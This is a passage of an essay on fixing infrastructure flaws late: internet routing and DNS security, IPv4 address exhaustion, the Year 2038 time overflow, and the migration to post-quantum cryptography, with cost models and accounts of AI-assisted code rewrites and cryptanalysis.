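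Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that developers can test AI systems in isolation and have more control over their deployment, but they understate how much this weakens the comparison with the early internet. A company that hosts a model can change it for every user overnight, which nobody could do with BGP. The comparison is closer for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

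### What the designers knew

The early designers knew that intruders were a problem. In December 1973 Robert Metcalfe, who later co-invented Ethernet, warned colleagues that outsiders could log on to the ARPANET too easily. Someone had crashed at least two machines, and two high school students in Los Angeles had got a powerful password on a third. David Clark, an MIT scientist who worked on the early internet, told Timberg that the designers knew about untrustworthy people but "thought we could exclude them". The historian Janet Abbate says they thought they were building a classroom, "and it turned into a bank". They did not expect the network's own users to attack one another.

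Engineers also wanted to include an encryption layer in the original TCP/IP specification, according to *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start* (Leyden, 2014). Vinton Cerf, who designed TCP/IP with Robert Kahn, recalls in *Eyes on the Internet?* (2015) that a research group at the National Security Agency (NSA) worked closely with him on encrypting packets of data. But the NSA kept its methods secret, so Cerf could not put them in an open standard.

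In 1976, academics published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. They published a practical method the next year. Cerf had already spent five years working on the internet by then and did not want to stop to add public-key cryptography, according to KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*. Cerf says the system "kind of got loose" before the developers could secure it, in remarks reproduced on the blog Afflictor.

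Other officials were thinking about secure networks. A former official of the Federal Communications Commission recalls on CircleID (2019) that a 1976 memo by Hal Folts, at the agency responsible for government communications in emergencies, eventually led to the NSA's Secure Data Network System. It is therefore too strong to say that nobody could have known what to secure. But securing a government network, which can issue keys to its members and keep everyone else out, is much easier than securing a network that anyone may join.

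Encryption would not have fixed routing. It can prove which network sent an announcement, but not that the network has a right to the addresses, so it would not have stopped Pakistan Telecom, which was a genuine network. American export rules also treated strong encryption as a weapon until the 1990s, so a protocol that required it could hardly have spread abroad. David Crocker, who helped develop modern email, thinks it is "silly" to suppose anyone could have solved these problems thirty or forty years ago, since he believes nobody knows how to solve them today.

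Crocker's view is too pessimistic, at least for routing. From the late 1980s, Merit Network, which ran the backbone of the American research internet, kept a database of which networks could announce which addresses. The backbone ignored other announcements. Commercial providers replaced the backbone in 1995. Some continued to check their customers' announcements, but no one required them to.

The attacks were also publicly known by then. In April 1989 Steven Bellovin, a researcher at Bell Labs, warned in print that an attacker could combine false routes with false name replies, as the thieves did to MyEtherWallet 29 years later. That is far beyond the limit of three or four years, but Bellovin was forecasting a mechanism and did not need to predict how people would use the internet. In 1998 a group of hackers called L0pht told the Senate that they could bring down the internet in half an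 hour. The *Washington Post*'s history, which the Daily Herald reprinted, calls the weak response "a tragedy of missed opportunity".

The best opportunity to improve routing security came between 1989 and 1995, when engineers had described attacks on routing and the US government still paid for the backbone. Officials could have required the commercial providers that took over to keep checking route announcements against a database. This would probably have been cheap, and it would have prevented many later accidents, but the database depended on accurate records and foreign networks could have ignored the requirement.

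### How far the repairs have spread

The modern fix for insecure routing is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), standardised in 2012. The registry that allocated a block of addresses certifies who holds it, and the holder signs a record naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the record. Since May 2024, 35 years after engineers first sketched the routing protocol, signed records have covered more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older and more common type of address. Most of the largest carriers now reject conflicting routes.

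RPKI would have stopped Pakistan Telecom's announcement, but it checks only the network at the start of a route, so an attacker can still pretend to be a neighbour of the rightful network. RPKI can also cause outages. In January 2024 an intruder logged in to Orange Spain's registry account, which had a weak password, and changed the signed records. Other networks then rejected Orange's genuine routes, and many of its customers lost service for several hours.

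DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC), the fix for domain names, has been adopted more slowly. The owner of a name signs its records, and a chain of further signatures lets a resolver check them. Engineers published a first version in 1997 and a workable one in 2005, and the top of the chain was ready in 2010. About a third of internet users now use resolvers that check signatures, but owners have signed no more than about 5% of .com names. A signing mistake can make a site unreachable, as Slack found when it tried to adopt DNSSEC in 2021. Cost and inconvenience seem to matter more than technical difficulty, because owners have signed more than half of the names in the Netherlands, where the registry gave discounts for signed names.

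Companies underinvest in cybersecurity when much of the benefit goes to others, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, and both repairs suffer from this problem. A network that signs its routes gains little unless other networks check them, and checking is of little use until many networks have signed.

Website owners got around part of the problem by encrypting their traffic and proving their identity with certificates. Browsers can usually detect a false site because it lacks the right certificate. Nearly all web browsing now has this protection, which supports Cerf's view that security is "retrofittable". But the companies that issue certificates often rely on the same routing and naming systems to check who controls a site. In 2022 thieves diverted traffic meant for a South Korean company, obtained a valid certificate for its domain, and stole about $1.9 million in cryptocurrency.

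### A shortage that could wait

The internet's designers also provided too few addresses. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion. In August 1990 the engineer Frank Solensky calculated that the most popular size of address block would run out by March 1994. Engineers responded in 1993 by allowing blocks of many more sizes, which wasted fewer addresses. In 1994 a working group forecast that all the addresses would run out between 2005 and 2011, and the central registry handed out its last blocks in February 2011. The group was forecasting up to 17 years ahead, although it only had to extend a trend in one number.

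The permanent fix, IPv6, uses 128-bit addresses, which provide enough for any foreseeable use. Engineers published it in 1995, but a machine that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. Early adopters therefore had to run both and gained almost nothing from adding IPv6.

Meanwhile, address sharing made the shortage tolerable. A home router gives each device a private address and replaces it with the router's single public address when data goes out. It also numbers each connection so that it can send replies to the right device. Internet providers now do the same for thousands of customers at once. Unlike RPKI or DNSSEC, sharing immediately helped whoever installed it, without anyone else's cooperation. The shortage also grew slowly and visibly as addresses became more expensive, whereas an insecure route may cause no trouble until someone abuses it.

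Sharing addresses makes it harder to connect users directly and to trace criminals. It has also delayed IPv6 by removing the urgency. Since 2024, Amazon has charged its cloud customers about $44 a year for each public IPv4 address. About half of Google's users now connect over IPv6, some three decades after engineers published it as a fix. The share is above 70% in France and India.

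## The Year 2038 problem, and whether AI will make late repair cheap

Many computers store the time as a 32-bit count of seconds, which will run out at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, an unrepaired system will give the date as 13 December 1901. Engineers know the fix and have already applied it to most ordinary computers. Old software and long-lived devices such as fuel gauges are in a much worse state, and their owners now have a new reason to delay repairs because AI may soon do the programming cheaply.

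### How the count runs out

Unix, an operating system from the early 1970s, keeps time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Its first manual, from 1971, described a clock that counted sixtieths of a second, which would have filled 32 bits in less than two and a half years. *Forward to the Past* (Umbelino, 2026) quotes Dennis Ritchie, a creator of the programming language C, on how the replacement was chosen: "Let's pick one thing that's not going to overflow for a while."

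One of the 32 bits shows whether the number is positive or negative. The other 31 allow a maximum of 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647, and the count of seconds since the start of 1970 will reach that maximum in January 2038. Adding one more second changes the sign bit, so the number becomes −2,147,483,648, which represents a date 68 years before 1970.

C programs inherited this format, and it spread to databases, network protocols and file formats well beyond Unix. Some programs store the time as an unsigned number, which extends the deadline to 7 February 2106, according to APNIC's *The last time* (2026). The permanent repair is to store the time in 64 bits, which will last for about 292 billion years.

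The effects of a wrong date depend on the system. Kaspersky's *Epochalypse Now* gives the example of lights set for seven every evening, which might keep working, and a heating system, which might shut down completely. Encryption adds a danger that hardly existed in 2000. Devices check one another's security certificates against the date, so a device with the wrong date may lose most of its connections even if its main program handles time correctly.

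### Why some failures come sooner

Any program that works with future dates can reach the limit early. A 30-year mortgage signed after 19 January 2008 ends after the limit, and Hackaday's *The Epochalypse* warns that software calculating such a loan could already fail. As in 1999, some owners learn of the problem from these early faults, but not those whose devices use only the current time.

Attackers can also trigger the fault before 2038 by setting a device's clock forward. Many devices take the time from a server, through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), or from GPS satellites. An attacker can forge either signal, and some devices let anyone reset their clocks remotely without a password. Pedro Umbelino, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, used forged signals in the company's laboratory to crash systems, corrupt their logs and lock users out. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is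 a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* reports that he has confirmed the fault in cars, routers, printers, alarms and smart televisions. He suspects, but has not confirmed, that it also affects power plants and missile systems.

Fuel gauges are the best-documented case. NVD's *CVE-2025-55067 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software weaknesses, describes a widely sold gauge whose clock resets to 1901 when the count runs out. The gauge then locks out its administrators and stops checking tanks for leaks. The entry's severity score assumes that an attacker who changes the clock has only basic access rights. CISA's *Veeder-Root TLS4B Automatic Tank Gauge System* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, reported that the maker had promised a fix but not yet released one, and that the agency knew of no attacks.

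Another maker, Dover, has released an update that stops attackers from changing the clock on its gauges. Such an update removes the immediate danger, but the count will still run out in 2038 unless the maker also changes how the gauge stores time.

### How far the repair has got

Even a well-understood repair can take years, as it did for Linux, the operating system in most of the affected devices that researchers have studied. In *The end of an Era*, Bergmann describes how he and John Stultz began repairing the kernel, the core of Linux, in 2014 and hoped to finish that year. They had more than 1,000 files to deal with, and the work took nearly six years. Much of the difficulty came from keeping old programs working while the time format changed. Developers rewrote one set of changes many times and broke Linux on one family of processors more than once.

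Other repairs could not start in earnest until the kernel was ready. The main C libraries, which let programs use the kernel, followed in 2020 and 2021. *The future of 32-bit support in the kernel* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Debian and Ubuntu, two of the most popular versions of Linux, became safe only in 2025. Debian's developers had found the time format in 6,429 software packages, according to Neowin's *Debian switches to 64-bit time completely to avoid Y2K38 disaster*. Programs and libraries that pass times to each other have to change together, or one will misread the other's numbers.

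Debian left its version for old 32-bit PCs unrepaired because that version exists to run old software. It warns users of its repaired 32-bit versions to rebuild any third-party software and check it for silent data loss. Many packages still have faults. At the conference Corbet was covering, Arnd Bergmann said that programs using one common Linux function have about a 50% chance of handling time correctly. He does not expect any 32-bit desktop system to survive 2038.

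Ordinary 64-bit computers are much less vulnerable, although they can still run old 32-bit programs or read old file formats that have the problem. Kaspersky considers every version of Windows released this century safe, but APNIC points out that 32-bit Windows applications can still fail. In MySQL, a popular database, one of the standard formats for storing times only works until 2038, so owners have to convert their data to another format.

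Nobody has a reliable count of the systems still at risk. Umbelino sampled about 1.5 million public time servers, of which 200,000 gave enough detail to assess. Almost 60% of those, roughly 120,000, ran 32-bit operating systems. The percentage may not hold for the other 1.3 million, since servers that reveal their details could be older or less carefully managed. A 32-bit operating system is also only a warning sign, because a recent one may already store time in 64 bits.

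His other counts come closer to the devices that matter most. About 500,000 devices reachable over the internet run Boa, a small web server used in routers, cameras and building controls, almost always on 32-bit systems. Boa's developers stopped maintaining it in 2005, although they had warned about 2038 on their Year 2000 compliance page in September 1999. None of these counts include devices not connected to the internet.

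Manufacturers are still adding to the number of devices at risk. Bergmann considers 32-bit systems obsolete for new products, but companies still make boards with the most common 32-bit Arm processors. In *32-bit Linux in 2025 and beyond* (2025), he expects Linux to need to support them for at least ten more years. New boards can run repaired software, but many will not. Darley says in *Pulling 32-bit time_t Asbestos out of the Open Source Ecosystem* that developers are still building the old 32-bit time format into libraries and tools for embedded devices.

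### Who has to do the work

Trey Darley and Umbelino founded the Epochalypse Project, a volunteer effort to coordinate repairs. Its *Time Integrity & Epoch Rollover Risk (2036–2038)* lists six obstacles. Many affected devices are built to run for 10 to 30 years, so some installed today will still be working in 2038. Updating industrial equipment may be risky or impossible. Owners often don't know which components contain the fault. One wrong clock can disrupt other systems that rely on it. Whoever makes a repair pays for it, while much of the benefit goes to others. Finally, much of the code belongs to the public commons, where it is unclear who should fund or oversee the work.

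Ownership has become a bigger problem since Y2K because, as Dash explains, programmers now rely on shared code to work faster. A fault in a small free library can reach hundreds of products whose makers have never read the library's code. But shared ownership did not prevent the repair of the Linux kernel. Linaro, an engineering organisation with member companies, assigned staff to the project, and an internship programme provided further help. The kernel attracted that effort because so many companies depended on it, and a minor library with one unpaid maintainer is much less likely to attract similar help.

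The mismatch between who bears the cost of a repair and who benefits from it also varies. Unlike a network that signs its internet routes, a petrol station that repairs its own gauge benefits even if nobody else acts. The incentive to make repairs is weakest for manufacturers, which may have stopped selling a device years before it fails, and for the maintainers of shared code.

### The case for letting AI do it later

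Automated tools made late Y2K repairs much cheaper. System owners who expect AI to do the same for Year 2038 repairs have a good reason to wait, and some people make a similar argument for leaving alignment research to AI systems. The evidence from 2026 that AI can do such work is impressive, at least for programming.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. He estimated that a small team would have needed a full year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code, during which it could not have fixed bugs or added features. Claude did it in 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* suggests that even a year might have been optimistic, since a nine-month rewrite could easily take two years if developers kept changing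 the original.

Sumner first worked out rules for the translation with Claude and tried them on three files. He then set up to 64 copies of Claude to work at once. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to look only for faults. In the first few minutes the copies began to overwrite one another's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. He had an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. But Anthropic's own coding tool has used the new version since June. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Willison, 2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices, or roughly 31 cents per line of the original.

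GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the AI cost about $120,000, which is about 15 cents a line before salaries. A date repair changes far fewer lines than a full rewrite, so the programming should cost even less if engineers have the source code and good tests.

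Bun had unusually good tests. They made about a million separate checks, and because they were written in a different language from both the old and new versions, Sumner could run them unchanged on the new one. The owner of a twenty-year-old pump controller may have no tests at all, and perhaps no source code. A commenter on Corbet's article recalls organisations that were running programs more than thirty years old without access to the source.

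AI can make up for some of the missing tests by proving that code meets a stated requirement. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Engineers had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel by older methods. A similar proof could establish that a library never stores a date in too few bits. But the proof would apply only to that code under the stated conditions, so it could not show that every device had received the corrected version.

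The price of running AI models is also falling quickly. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on benchmark test questions falls about 13-fold a year. A finished repair also needs people to supervise the work, test it on real equipment and install it, and their wages are not falling at that rate.

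### What waiting saves

Suppose a repair costs 80 in programming and 20 in finding and physically replacing devices. If programming costs halve every year, after five years they fall to 80 / 2^5, or 2.5, and the whole repair costs 22.5. The table also shows a case where programming costs fall 13-fold each year, and one where they halve each year but replacement costs rise by 10% a year because companies keep installing faulty devices. The figures leave out discounting.

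| Years of waiting | Programming costs halve yearly | Programming costs fall 13-fold yearly | Programming costs halve, replacement costs rise 10% yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 26.2 | 62 |
| 2 | 40 | 20.5 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 20.0 | 36.6 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 34.7 |
| 8 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 43.2 |

Waiting saves a lot at first, which is a serious argument against paying for all the programming now. But most of the saving comes in the first few years. If prices fall faster, the saving comes sooner, but the floor stays at 20. In the last column, the cost is lowest after four years, at 34.3, and then rises.

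An owner can also replace the devices now and do the programming in five years. This costs the same 22.5 as leaving both until then, and it removes part of the danger earlier. Replacement can wait for devices that will wear out before 2038 anyway, but only if the owner knows which ones they are and makes sure the new ones are safe. An inventory and a rule against buying faulty devices are therefore worthwhile now, however cheap programming becomes.

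AI may somewhat reduce the minimum cost of late repair. It can search old programs for the fault, read suppliers' documents and compare a company's records with lists of vulnerable models. According to Kaspersky, no such list is complete yet. Someone also still has to visit any device that can't be reached over a network.

### Devices that nobody can update

Umbelino estimates that replacing 50,000 fuel gauges would take three to six years and cost $1 billion to $1.8 billion, or $20,000 to $36,000 each. Better software would shorten very little of this work, because for each gauge a specialist has to obtain permits, take tanks out of use, install and calibrate the new equipment, and pass an inspection.

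He considers four to five years most realistic. At that pace, replacing one gauge at each of the 192,000 American sites with regulated underground tanks would take 15 to 19 years, but only about 11 years remain. This is an upper limit, because nobody knows how many sites have a faulty gauge, makers can repair some with software, and companies could train more technicians. Lead time still matters if fewer gauges need replacing. If owners waited until the end of 2031 and the work then took six years, they would finish less than three weeks before the count runs out.

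Some of these devices would fail harmlessly, and it is reasonable to repair those only after they fail. A television that displays the wrong date can wait for a repair, unless a hospital relies on it during surgery. Owners therefore need to know how people use each device as well as whether it has the fault.

### Attackers have the same tools

AI that can repair old code cheaply can also help attackers find faults in it. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI tools had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

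An attacker can set a clock forward, so each year of waiting carries some risk. In the example, if programming costs halve yearly and expected losses from attacks are 4 a year, waiting is worthwhile for four years, because the fourth year saves 5 and the fifth only 2.5. If expected losses are 15 a year, the owner should wait only two years. The risk of attack shortens the sensible delay but doesn't always rule out waiting. Owners can also reduce the risk in the meantime by taking devices off the public internet and controlling who can change their clocks.

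### Hurried patching

If organisations wait until AI makes repairs cheap, many could install them at the same time. Even careful repairs can cause new faults, as they did during the slow conversion of Linux, and a rush leaves less time to find them.

In November 2026 the National Security Agency had an outage that the US director of national intelligence attributed to patching flaws that AI had found. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article from that month, lists it among several failures within a week, including ones at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked, so only the NSA's is good evidence that patching in a hurry is dangerous.

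The flaws behind that rush were a surprise, but system owners have known about the 2038 deadline for decades. They can test a repair on an isolated copy of a system with its clock set forward, then install it on a few machines and watch for problems before updating the rest. A company that waits until 2037 may pay less for the repair but will have to install it everywhere at once.

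## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

No quantum computer can yet break the encryption that protects most internet traffic, and nobody knows when one will be able to. Governments and companies are replacing the encryption anyway, because the work takes many years and an attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it once such a machine exists.

### What public-key encryption protects

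Most encrypted data is locked and unlocked with the same secret key, a method called symmetric encryption. Two strangers on the internet don't share a key, so their computers first use public-key cryptography to agree on one. Each side publishes one number and keeps a related one private. Public-key cryptography also provides digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can make but anyone can check. A phone uses these signatures to confirm that an update came from its manufacturer, and Bitcoin uses them to confirm that a coin's owner agreed to spend it.

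RSA and elliptic curve cryptography depend on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, the private key comes from two large prime numbers and the public key contains their product, so anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. In elliptic curve cryptography, a computer starts at a known point on a curve, repeats a kind of addition a secret number of times, and publishes the resulting point. An attacker has to find the secret number from the two points. Ordinary computers might need billions of years to solve either problem, according to *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* (Chua, 2026).

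In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster method for a quantum computer. To factor a number N, the method picks another number, a, and looks at the remainders when N divides a, a^2, a^3 and so on. These remainders eventually repeat. With N = 15 and a = 7, they are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then 7 again, so the pattern has a period of 4. Raising 7 to half that period gives 49. The numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. (If the chosen number gives no useful result, the method tries another.)

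For a number of 2,048 bits, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can represent a combination of many values at once. It can calculate the remainders for a vast range of powers together and then make the results interfere, so that a measurement probably reveals the period. A version of this method finds the secret number in elliptic curve cryptography. Symmetric encryption has no such pattern, and the digital rights group EFF expects phone storage encryption to survive if its keys are long enough.

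### Harm that starts before the machine exists

An attacker who records an encrypted conversation also records the exchange that set up its key. With a quantum computer, the attacker could later recover that key and read the conversation. Switching to new encryption at that point would not protect the conversation, because the attacker would already have a copy. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

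Signatures carry a different risk. Nobody can use a future machine to forge a signature in the past, so it is enough to replace signatures before the machine arrives. But manufacturers often build the keys that check signatures into devices, where they may stay for decades. Google announced in March 2026, in *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, that it would now prioritize signatures and other forms of authentication. A plausible reason, which Ivezic (2026) gives in *Google Just Drew a Line in the Sand*, is that early quantum computers will be scarce and expensive, and an attacker would gain more from one key that can sign malicious software updates than from many old messages.

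### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expressed the timing problem in a simple form. Let x be the number of years data must stay secret, y the number of years migration to new encryption will take, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. Some data will be exposed if:

x + y > z

This is because the last data sent under the old encryption, y years from now, must stay secret for another x years.

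Suppose that at the end of 2026 a company starts a five-year migration, and that its commercial plans must stay secret for ten years. If the machine arrives at the end of 2035, z is 9. Since 10 + 5 is more than 9, some plans will still be sensitive when the machine arrives. These are the plans sent between the start of 2026 and the end of the migration in 2031. If the machine arrives at the end of 2030, z is only 4, and plans sent since the start of 2021 are exposed. The company would also spend the last year of its migration using encryption that someone could already break.

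| Data | Years it must stay secret | Years to migrate | Exposed if machine arrives at end of 2035 | Exposed if machine arrives at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card details | 3 | 5 | None | Sent 2028–2031 |
| Commercial plans | 10 | 5 | Sent 2026–2031 | Sent 2021–2031 |
| Diplomatic messages | 25 | 5 | Sent 2011–2031 | Sent 2006–2031 |
| Payment card details, slow migration | 3 | 12 | Sent 2033–2038 | Sent 2028–2038 |

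It is already too late only if x alone is greater than z, although people often assume it is too late whenever the inequality holds. The card company in the first row could still protect everything from a 2030 machine by migrating within a year, but no migration can protect diplomatic messages that someone copied in 2015.

Ivezic, a consultant who sells migration services, cites a study that estimates a lead time of 5 to 7 years for small organisations and 12 to 15 or more for large ones. If y is 12, a quantum computer arriving in 2035 could read even data that needs no lasting secrecy. But guidance from the US standards agency, NIST, recommends starting with data that is particularly sensitive or must stay secret for a long time, which makes y much smaller for that data.

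The inequality also leaves out how much a quantum computer could decrypt. Many systems create a fresh key for each connection, so an attacker has to break the keys one by one. A machine that took ten days per key could break about 36 a year, while one that took 18 minutes could break about 29,000. Either machine would be a serious threat to a foreign ministry but could not read everyone's old messages.

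### How the required machine got smaller

Qubits are error-prone, so designers combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of the machine needed to break encryption therefore depend on how efficient the algorithm and the error correction are.

| Date of estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours |
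| May 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | under 1 million | about a week |
| March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 500,000 | 18 minutes |
| March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 26,000 | 10 days |
| March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 10,000 | 3 years |
| March 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 100,000 | 97 days |

The 2019 estimate, from Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, assumes that one in a thousand operations goes wrong. The paper's formula gives about 6,200 logical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025) cut this to about 1,400, although the number of the most resource-intensive operations rose from 2.6 billion to 6.5 billion. The rest of the reduction in machine size came from better error correction. The new machine would be about a twentieth of the size but would run for about twenty times as long, so the total work hardly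 changed. The change still helps an attacker, because waiting a week is much easier than building a machine with 20 million qubits.

The estimate of 500,000 qubits comes from Google's researchers and is for elliptic curves. These need shorter keys and are easier for a quantum computer to break, so the drop from 1 million does not measure progress on a single problem. Chua reports that half of the calculation depends only on the curve. A machine could do that half in advance and finish in nine minutes once a Bitcoin payment appeared, while a payment takes ten minutes on average to go through. The paper with these results, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), withholds the design but gives a mathematical proof that the researchers have it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted that withholding it would help for long, because other groups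 now know that a smaller design exists.

The last three rows come from Oratomic, a Californian start-up that plans to use neutral atoms as qubits. These atoms can interact over long distances, which allows more efficient error correction. With 10,000 such qubits, breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 120 years. Maria Violaris, a physicist at another quantum computing company, told Chua that the faster designs rely on more speculative assumptions about future hardware.

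Existing machines are far smaller. Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 qubits, and the company's design would need nearly 5,000 times as many. A laboratory run by one of Oratomic's founders has trapped 6,100 atoms in an array, not far short of 10,000, but has not yet used the array to compute anything. Google's researchers warn against expecting steady growth, because progress comes from overcoming particular barriers to scaling. This makes it hard to use the size of the largest machine as a trigger for starting the migration, since a breakthrough could leave much less time than the migration needs.

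### Choosing and installing the replacement

In 2016, NIST asked cryptographers to propose algorithms that neither ordinary nor quantum computers could break. It published the first three standards for this "post-quantum" cryptography in 2024. One, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a key, and the other two are for digital signatures.

The case for waiting was strong in 2016, when estimates of the number of qubits needed to break encryption were far higher than the 20 million estimated in 2019. But if NIST had waited for the May 2025 estimate and then taken the same eight years, it would have had no standards until 2033. The competition cost little compared with replacing the world's encryption. It also gave cryptographers the years they need to look for weaknesses in new algorithms, which is the part of the lead time that money could least easily shorten.

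NIST's draft timetable would discourage use of the older algorithms after 2030 and ban them from federal systems after 2035. In March 2026 Google decided to finish its own migration by 2029, citing progress in quantum hardware, error correction and estimates of the resources needed to break encryption. Microsoft and Cloudflare have set the same date. In June President Trump brought forward the deadlines for the government's most important systems, to the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for digital signatures (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

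Adoption has been quickest where a few large companies control the software. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM. EFF estimated in spring 2026 that up to about four in ten websites supported a post-quantum key exchange, though measurements vary widely. Website owners also depend on their suppliers. For example, Ubuntu users got the necessary settings for the popular web server NGINX only with version 26.04 of the operating system. Adoption has still been much faster than for signed domain names, partly because a site and its visitors benefit from a better key exchange as soon as both support it.

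Signatures are further behind. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes the same gap in a review by MITRE, a research organisation that advises the US government. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the main new standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic curve method, so engineers are redesigning website certificates to make room. Android 17 uses ML-DSA, but EFF expects some hardware to miss the 2029 date, including the secure processors that companies use to handle private data in the cloud.

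### Attacks that need no quantum computer

The older algorithms also face faster attacks from ordinary computers. Since 2020, the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

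These records do not threaten the usual 2,048-bit keys. The standard formula for the best known method on ordinary computers implies that factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number tens of billions of times as much. Weis thinks that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. NIST had told federal agencies to stop signing with keys of that length by the end of 2013, nearly thirteen years before these records. That change was fairly easy because owners needed longer keys but no new algorithm.

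On 2 December 2026, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected encryption already in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but asked organisations to upgrade quickly. YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, backed the call within hours.

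Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses. Both companies will withhold their methods and switch their own systems to new encryption by mid-2027, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). They did not name the affected algorithms but said NIST's post-quantum standards were safe from these attacks, according to The Rupture Brief (2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography.

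If the companies are right about the new standards, the same replacement works against both threats, so organisations that migrated because of quantum computers also protected themselves against one they had not foreseen. Nearsightedness therefore did less harm here than it might have. The discoveries also mean that planners using Mosca's inequality should measure z to the first practical attack of any kind, which may come well before a large quantum computer.

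### The case against hurrying

Sceptics can point out that experts have described a code-breaking quantum computer as 15 to 20 years away since about 2015. If it does not arrive until 2050, many of today's systems will wear out first, and their owners could have switched to post-quantum encryption through routine replacement, without a special programme. This is a good reason to leave some old equipment alone, especially if it handles nothing that must stay secret, but a poor reason to buy new equipment that uses the old algorithms. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

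Many people remember Y2K as a false alarm, which also helps the sceptics. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation makes a threat look exaggerated. But Ivezic points out in *Q-Day (Y2Q) vs. Y2K* that the quantum threat involves an adversary. A government that secretly broke an encryption method would have every reason to hide it, so its victims could not rely on noticing the failure and fixing it then.

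Migration has drawbacks too. Ivezic reports that in tests by a group of companies working with NIST, using old and new algorithms together roughly halved the amount of data a network could carry. Hasty work can also introduce mistakes. Ryan (2026) warned in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that rushing to change keys or algorithms in response to one recent discovery would be more dangerous than leaving them alone. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that after the NSA's warning, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for urgent planning at organisations with sensitive data but a "measured approach" for most users.

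The most troubling objection is that the new algorithms may be flawed. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a later signature standard. The security company Entrust argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) that competitions are meant to find such flaws before anyone depends on an algorithm. That is a fair defence of NIST's process, but AI may also find flaws in algorithms that NIST has already approved.

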